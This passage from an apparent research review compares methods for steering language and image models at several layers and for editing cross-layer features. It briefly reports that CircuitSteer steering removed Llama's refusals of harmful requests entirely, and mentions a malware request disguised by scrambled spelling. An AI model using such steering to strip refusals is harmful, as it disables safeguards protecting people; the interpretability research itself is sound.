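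Each link's score is the share of target prompts (toxic ones, for example) where it appears minus the share of contrasting prompts where it does. A link found on 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.30. Saadatinia and colleagues keep the 30 highest-scoring links, average the decoder vectors of the linked features at each layer, and subtract a multiple of that average from the stream.

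The cosine condition is meant to stop the pushes from cancelling each other, but it is weak. In practice, it excludes opposed features more than it selects aligned ones. At a cosine of 0.10, which is an angle of 84 degrees, two pushes of length 1 have a combined length of 1.48, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular pushes and 2 for parallel ones.

Saadatinia and colleagues tested the parts of the method by changing one at a time, keeping the steering strength fixed for each model. The table shows how far the average score for the unwanted behaviour fell, with a dash where the text failed the fluency test. Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

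| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No cosine condition | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only opposed features | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| One layer | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

In this table, the evidence for steering several layers comes from Gemma, where only the full method works for sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a single layer did equally well on toxicity and clearly better on sycophancy, with better fluency too.

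The fluency test divides the perplexity of the steered text (a measure of how unpredictable it is) by that of the unsteered text, and accepts any ratio from 0.01 to 1.5. The lower limit is very loose. The full method's ratio for toxicity in Llama was 0.12, so the steered text was much more predictable than the unsteered text, as repetitive text often is.

### Ordinary vectors at the same layers

To check whether CircuitSteer performs better only because it uses more layers, Saadatinia and colleagues added ordinary difference-in-means vectors at the same four layers of Gemma. These vectors reduced toxicity by up to 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's 0.113. But they passed the fluency test at only two of the seven strengths tried, one of them zero, while CircuitSteer passed at all seven. For sycophancy, the ordinary vectors failed the test at every strength except zero.

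This matches the layers but not the lengths of the vectors. Averaging nine perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length one third, whereas a difference in means can be much longer. The same seven strengths could therefore make small changes with CircuitSteer and large ones with the ordinary vectors. Ordinary vectors that fail at a strength of 1 might still work at 0.2.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. At a strength of 3, an ordinary vector at one layer reduced toxicity by 0.101, more than CircuitSteer did at four layers (0.086). Adding ordinary vectors at more layers left the reduction at 0.101 but raised the perplexity ratio from 1.31 to 6.37. Toxicity had probably already reached its floor, so the extra vectors could only damage the output.

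Results from a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, hint more strongly that steering at extra layers does more than add strength. With ordinary vectors at one layer, raising the strength from 1 to 4 increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.122 to 0.209. Ordinary vectors at several layers achieved a reduction of 0.241 at a strength of 1. Strength alone could explain this only if those vectors were together more than four times as long as the single vector. A badly chosen single layer would also explain it.

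The largest effect is harder to attribute to steering at several layers. CircuitSteer cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 89% to zero, while an ordinary vector at one layer left them at 92% at the same nominal strength. But the two vectors came from different contrasts, measured at different tokens. CircuitSteer also raised median perplexity from 13.4 to 35.7, a ratio of 2.7, which exceeds the limit of 1.5 used in the main tests.

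### Gains that depend on the model

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, found that steering at every layer can help one model and harm another. They first fine-tuned small sets of extra weights, called adapters, to make a model write in a certain style. They then calculated how the activations at each layer begin to change as the adapter's strength $s$ rises from zero, and averaged this over prompts $x$:

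$$v_\ell=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial h_\ell(x,s)}{\partial s}\Big|_{s=0}\right].$$

The three styles, steered alone and in combination, were elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. The table gives the average percentage of replies that showed a requested style. The last column shows how widely the all-layer push is spread across layers. It would be 4 if four layers had vectors of equal length and the rest had none.

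| Model | One layer | All layers | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 11.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 20.3 |

Most of Mistral's decline comes from analogies, which fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. Gemma's small gain combines a rise in archaic language, from 35.4% to 45.6%, with a slight fall in bullet points. How widely the push is spread doesn't predict which models improve, since Mistral's spread lies between those of the two models that did.

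Kunda and colleagues used different adapters for the two settings and don't report matching the total strength, so the number of layers wasn't the only difference. Their classifiers also detect style, not fluency. Still, the Mistral result shows that adding vectors at more layers doesn't guarantee a stronger effect.

### The best layer for each prompt

Steering at several layers might also work better than steering at one because different prompts respond at different layers. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested every layer on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. They measured steerability, the slope of the line relating steering strength to the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other answer.

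The best layer to steer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 6.5 layers away in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Using each question's own best layer raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These gains are upper limits, because they come from trying every layer on each question and keeping the best, which can never do worse than a fixed layer. W2S, a small network from Gadgil and colleagues that predicts the layer from the question, raised steerability by about 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen with ordinary steering vectors.

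A fixed set of several layers is more likely than a single fixed layer to include one where steering works well for a given prompt. Steering at the whole set could therefore work better on average, even if no individual prompt needs more than one layer.

Gadgil and colleagues also steered at the two or three layers that W2S ranked highest. On multiple-choice questions, two layers worked best with ordinary vectors, but one layer worked best with vectors that a network generated for each prompt. On longer answers, steering at two or three layers generally helped. Steerability is especially sensitive to unmatched steering strength. If two layers each give a slope of 1.5 and their effects simply add, the slope doubles without any interaction between the layers, so the cases where one layer did better are more surprising.

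### Choosing layers together or in turn

A researcher who steers at several layers can choose all the layers from the unsteered model or choose each one with the previous pushes in place. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) call the first procedure simultaneous and the second sequential, and compare them in *TopoSteer*.

The method ranks layers without steering the model. At each layer, it rescales the coordinates of the activations and takes the difference between the two activations for each pair of contrasting prompts. It treats each difference as a point and scores the layer by the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. A layer scores highly when the differences vary a lot from pair to pair. This is nearly the opposite of the usual preference for layers that cleanly separate the two groups of prompts.

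In the simultaneous version, the highest-scoring layers each receive their own difference-in-means vector. In the sequential version, the researcher steers at the best layer, reruns the prompts, recalculates all the vectors and scores, and picks the next layer. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer over six persona tasks, in percent.

| Model | Unsteered | 1 layer | 2, together | 2, in turn | 3, together | 3, in turn |
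|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.3 |

Each added layer received a full-strength vector, so the total push grew from left to right, but only the Llama models gained much, and Qwen 3B fell below its unsteered score. The choice of layers can matter more than the number of layers. A variant of the method that ignores the size of each difference chose other layers for Qwen 3B and raised its score to 71.8% with one layer, 77.6% with two and 79.7% with three.

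Choosing the layers in turn was worse in eight of the ten comparisons, though usually by less than half a point. Stale directions can cause trouble in concept removal, but steering disturbs later directions less. Projection removes the difference between the two groups at the edited layer, whereas steering adds the same vector to both groups and leaves that difference unchanged. Later differences change only because later layers are nonlinear, so the sequential procedure has little to correct. The procedure can also leave a vector out of date, because the second layer chosen may come before the first.

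The evidence for the ranking method is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator, an earlier method, in 10 of 15 simultaneous comparisons, counting the better of TopoSteer's two variants each time. The standard variant alone won seven, lost seven and tied one.

### Features that detect and features that act

A layer can represent a concept clearly and still be a bad place to steer. On one persona task, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering Llama 8B at early layers changed almost nothing, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers did harm.

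Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) drew a distinction that helps explain this: input features are active when the text has some property, while output features change what the model writes when someone strengthens them. For example, if later layers use a feature that marks French text only to interpret the prompt, adding its decoder vector may not visibly change the language of the reply. Saadatinia and colleagues cite this work as evidence that SAE steering gets much closer to the performance of simpler probes when researchers choose features by their causal influence instead of how strongly they activate.

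CircuitSteer selects features by when they activate, so some of its 30 links may join features that only detect toxic text. TopoSteer also computes its scores entirely from activations on prompts. PIVOT instead trains its vectors on the replies they produce, which may be one reason its steering at several layers was so effective.

### Whether later layers push back

Saadatinia and colleagues suggest that steering at several layers stops later layers from undoing the change to the residual stream. They don't measure this, and none of the other studies records how later components respond to steering. A weak effect from steering at one layer could mean that later layers cancelled the change or that they never used that direction.

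Even if steering at several layers has a larger effect than steering at one layer with the same total strength, a different single layer might work better still. Suppose layer 15 cancels half of any steering applied at earlier layers. Steering with strength 2 at layer 10 then has a final effect of 1. Splitting that strength equally between layers 10 and 20 gives $0.5+1=1.5$, but applying all of it at layer 20 gives 2.

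PIVOT's results look different from this example. Vectors at the late layers did worst on their own for most teaching moves, and removing them from the full set did not make the results worse. Avoiding compensation is therefore probably not the main reason that steering at 12 layers worked well there, although the late layers may come too late to change which teaching move the model makes.

A direct test would measure how much each later head and MLP contributes to the target logit, with and without the push, and then repeat the measurements with a second push in place. If the later components are counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues found, they should oppose the push more strongly as the total signal they receive grows. Steering at more layers would then outweigh the compensation without preventing it.

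## Using one cross-layer feature to edit many layers

To edit a concept at twelve layers, a researcher normally has to find twelve directions. A feature of a crosscoder or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) already has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so one feature could supply all of them. To turn the feature off, the researcher subtracts its activation times its decoder vector at each of those layers. The result depends on whether the decoder vectors describe what the residual stream contains or what each layer adds to it.

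### States and additions

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream reconstructs the stream's state after each layer. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 units of a French signal and layers 6 and 7 don't change it. The stream then carries 4 units after each of these layers, so the French feature has to contribute 4 units at each one to reconstruct it. Subtracting 4 units after layer 5 removes the signal completely. Subtracting 4 more after layer 6 leaves −4, and doing so again after layer 7 leaves −8.

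A CLT describes what each layer's MLP adds to the signal. Suppose the MLPs of the three layers add 1, 2 and 1 units, so the signal builds up to 4. The CLT feature then contributes 1, 2 and 1 units, and subtracting each contribution from the corresponding MLP's output keeps the signal at zero in every layer.

But this works only if each MLP keeps writing what it wrote in the ordinary run. If layers 6 and 7 write French only when they detect layer 5's signal, they write nothing after the first subtraction, so also subtracting their 2 and 1 units overshoots. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this double counting could compound over many layers.

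| | After layer 5 | After layer 6 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of 4 units, no edit | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Crosscoder feature subtracted at every layer | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Additions of 1, 2 and 1, no edit | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| CLT feature subtracted, MLPs otherwise fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLT feature subtracted, MLPs free to respond | 0 | −2 | −3 |

Repeated projection doesn't overshoot in this way, because it removes only as much of the signal as is still there.

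The crosscoder rows come from arithmetic rather than an experiment, but the excess could be large in practice. Lindsey and colleagues found that many crosscoder features keep long decoder vectors through most of the model. One remedy is to subtract only the change from one layer's contribution to the next, which is 4, 0 and 0 units in the first example. These changes represent what each layer adds rather than the accumulated state, so subtracting them can also double count when later layers respond to the edit. They also include the attention heads' output, whereas a CLT covers only the MLPs.

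Another remedy is to overwrite the residual stream at each layer with its value from an unedited run, minus the feature's contribution. If the edit covers every token, however, the layers after the last edit receive only the state written there, so the result is the same as editing that last layer alone.

### Constrained patching

To avoid double counting with a CLT, Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure they call constrained patching:

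1. Run the unedited model on a prompt. Record the MLP outputs $y^\ell$, the attention patterns and the chosen feature's activation $a$.
2. Choose a multiplier $M$ and a range of layers. Setting $M$ to 0 turns the feature off, and setting it to −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, calculate a new MLP output, $y^\ell+(M-1)\,a\,d^\ell$, where $d^\ell$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
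4. Run the model with the MLPs in the range fixed at these outputs, and with every attention pattern fixed at its ordinary value.
5. Let the MLPs after the range respond, and measure the changes in later features and in the logits.

In the example with additions of 1, 2 and 1, turning the feature off over layers 5 and 6 holds both layers' contributions at zero. Layer 7's contribution can still change. If layer 7 wrote its 1 unit because it detected French in the stream, it now writes nothing, but if it got the information from another token, it still writes 1 unit.

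Extending the range to more layers edits more of the feature's later contributions, but it also prevents more of the later features from responding. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond that promote parts of the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further. In their main tests, they ended the range at whichever layer gave the largest effect on the logit, which makes the edits look as strong as possible.

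Fixing the MLPs also prevents them from compensating. Suppose layer 7 would write 3 units of French instead of 1 once the earlier signal was gone. A range ending at layer 6 would reveal this response, but a range ending at layer 7 would replace it with zero. The edit would then look complete, even though the model would restore most of the signal if it ran freely. Because the attention patterns are fixed everywhere, the test also misses compensation from heads that would attend to different tokens after the edit. Constrained patching therefore can't rule out compensation when the model runs freely, even if the edit appears to remove the whole signal.

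In an alternative called iterative patching, the researchers recalculate the CLT's features inside the range after each change. This includes the knock-on effects that the CLT represents, but repeated encoding and decoding can make errors cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the constrained version for testing a graph because it changes fewer things at once.

Turning a feature off often doesn't change the prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their ordinary activations. In the acronym example, reversing a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its ordinary activation had a clear effect. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism. Like steering, such a strong edit tests only whether a feature can control the output, and it may also increase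 the counterweights' opposing effect.

### How well graphs predict an edit

An attribution graph shows which features an edit should affect. In tests that used constrained patching over each feature's own layer and the next two, the predicted and measured changes in later features had a rank correlation of 0.72. This correlation compares only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't test whether features rose or fell as predicted.

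Ameisen and colleagues ran this test partly because inactive components might switch on and dampen the effect of an ablation. In the examples they plotted, relatively few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence but no measured effect. This is some evidence that, when attention is held fixed, later MLPs usually don't cancel an edit to a feature.

Graphs predict the direction of a change better than its size, so they are a poor guide to how strong an edit should be. One layer after a change, the local replacement model's response differed from the original model's by a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers the directions diverged gradually, but the errors in size grew extremely large, especially with bigger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed.

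For the addition problem "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path for the final digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the final-digit path and left the others mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

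Some graphs don't identify anything useful to edit. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph attributed the answer "B" to features that mark tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which apparently depended on attention. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to the prompt.

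An edit can also activate features that were inactive in the ordinary run and are therefore missing from its graph. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features, so removing a familiar name's features could activate the "can't answer" ones. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search could also find reserves.

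### Why one concept needs several features

One feature rarely covers a whole concept, even when it spans many layers. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Features from larger CLTs tended to be narrower. Turning off one feature would leave the model able to say "during" in contexts that feature doesn't cover.

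Several features can also play the same role on a single prompt. In the acronym example, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. All three matter because the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group such features into a "supernode" and edit them together. They look for features that promote one another and affect later features in the same direction.

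Grouping features into a supernode makes an edit more complete on one prompt but can make it less specific on others. For example, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. This does no harm when the edit applies to one sentence about basketball, but turning the feature off everywhere would affect unrelated text.

A later feature that weakens the French signal should stay on, because turning it off would strengthen whatever signal remains. A search for features related to French might include it, so the sign of a feature's effect matters as much as its topic.

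### Grouping features automatically

Ameisen and colleagues built their supernodes by hand because no automatic method they tried could produce all the groups they needed. Birardi and Paulo (2026) replaced this manual work with fixed rules in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a preprint first posted in November 2025. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features.

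The method starts from the graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes related prompts, usually four or five, called probes, and the researchers record where each feature is most active in each probe. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the Texas group. A feature that peaks on words such as "is" just before "Austin" joins a group for saying "Austin". Other rules identify features that respond to several related words or to a relationship between them.

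On the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 features into five groups. The automatic groups accounted for more of the graph, with a completeness score of 0.83 compared with 0.70, but they contained over twenty times as many features.

A swap experiment is a better test of the groups. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features of one state and amplified those of another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They let attention change, unlike in constrained patching. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups succeeded in 40 cases and the human-labeled groups in 38. Random features, matched for number and layer, never succeeded. However, the human labels covered only the Texas features, so both versions used automatic groups for the source state.

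The automatic groups succeeded on 72.8% of the 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for features chosen for their overall influence in the graph. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups for each pair and searched for a strength that worked, so these rates are higher than a single fixed edit would achieve. They ran a similar search over strengths for the controls.

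Editing more groups often made the swap less successful. Success rates were 14 to 33 percentage points higher when the edit used only the features for the intermediate step and the answer (the state and its capital) than when it also used those for the input (the city). One reason may be that amplifying both the city and state features adds the same signal twice. The city features normally help activate the state features, and the method also adds each feature's decoder vectors at later layers while the model runs freely. Birardi and Paulo didn't test this explanation, but they found that strong edits could overshoot and disrupt the text.

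In three of the four domains, random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, although they rarely led the model to the intended new answer. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed the right concept. The successful swaps also don't show that a deletion would last, because a strongly amplified replacement can outweigh compensation by later layers.

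### Choosing features from a graph in image models

A graph takes much more computation than a list of features that are active together, so it should yield a better set of features to edit. *DifFRACT*, a preprint (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), tested this in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each MLP they studied, so each feature writes at only one layer, and an edit must combine features to cover several layers.

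FLUX often ignores an unusual colour in the prompt. Asked for a white stop sign, it tends to draw a red one. Mazur and colleagues always reversed an image feature for red and added three companion features from the text stream. Every set had four features, and the researchers varied only how they chose the companions. They multiplied each activation by −80 and let the rest of the model respond. An annotator who didn't know which edit had produced each image judged 240 images per method, from eight prompts:

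| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Strongest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph and co-activation did not differ statistically significantly in colour. The graph's advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, although the gap was smaller when a vision-language model judged the same images. Three of the eight prompts also came from an earlier experiment in which the graph's features had worked well.

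The 13.8% is about 33 images, and 30 of them came from the prompt for a blue strawberry, where the graph's features destroyed the object every time. On the other seven prompts, they destroyed the object in about 3 of 210 images. Red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing everything that links the object to red removed the object too.

In two other image models, the graph did better than co-activation on both measures. Among images that showed the usual colour before the edit, the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% of cases in FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for co-activation. In SD3.5-medium, the figures were 65.7% for the graph and 41.4% for co-activation. A vision-language model made all of these judgements.

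Graphs can also find features that a search for the concept's own words would miss. For a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues compared five features active on the words "baseball bat" with five that the graph linked to related words such as "glove". When they suppressed the related features, 87.5% of images kept the bat's shape but lost its identity, typically showing a plain stick instead. Suppressing the bat's own features had this effect in 27.1% of images and replaced or removed the object in 45.8%. When they suppressed both sets, only 2.1% of images still had a recognisable object, though that edit used twice as many features.

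Another graph contained a feature that was active on "dog" and suppressed features for cats. Reversing this feature on prompts for a dog never produced a cat in 36 images. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 images but produced only one cat. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 13 images. As Mazur and colleagues point out, the strengths differed as well as the features, so the experiment doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect. But it suggests that replacing a concept can require disabling whatever suppresses its replacement.

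### Comparing the kinds of feature

Kaneko and colleagues directly compared crosscoders, CLTs and per-layer features for steering. They added a vector of feature activations at every layer to make text more positive or more negative. To match the total effect, they adjusted each method's strength until the output probabilities had moved by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. The table shows the average change in a classifier's probability that the text was positive:

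| Features | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.124 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.115 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.129 |
| Per-layer transcoder | 0.131 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| CLT | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.170 | 0.137 |
| Crosscoder | 0.149 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.158 |
| S2S | 0.167 | 0.186 | 0.197 | 0.152 |

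Crosscoders were slightly better for steering than CLTs, and both were better than ordinary SAEs and transcoders. But end-to-end SAEs, which each cover one layer and are trained to preserve the model's output, beat CLTs in all four models and crosscoders in three. Spanning several layers therefore seems to matter less for steering than learning features that affect the output.

This comparison used many features at once and added a concept instead of removing one. Matching the output shift may also hide the main weakness of a crosscoder edit. In steering, counting the same push several times only makes it stronger, and a lower strength can correct for that. Removal, however, has to bring the signal to zero at every layer. For the state of 4 units, no single strength does this at all three layers. Subtracting a fraction $s$ of the feature's contribution after each layer leaves $4-4s$, $4-8s$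 and $4-12s$. With $s=1$, the first is zero but the last is −8. With $s=\tfrac13$, the last is zero, but two thirds of the signal remains after the first edit.
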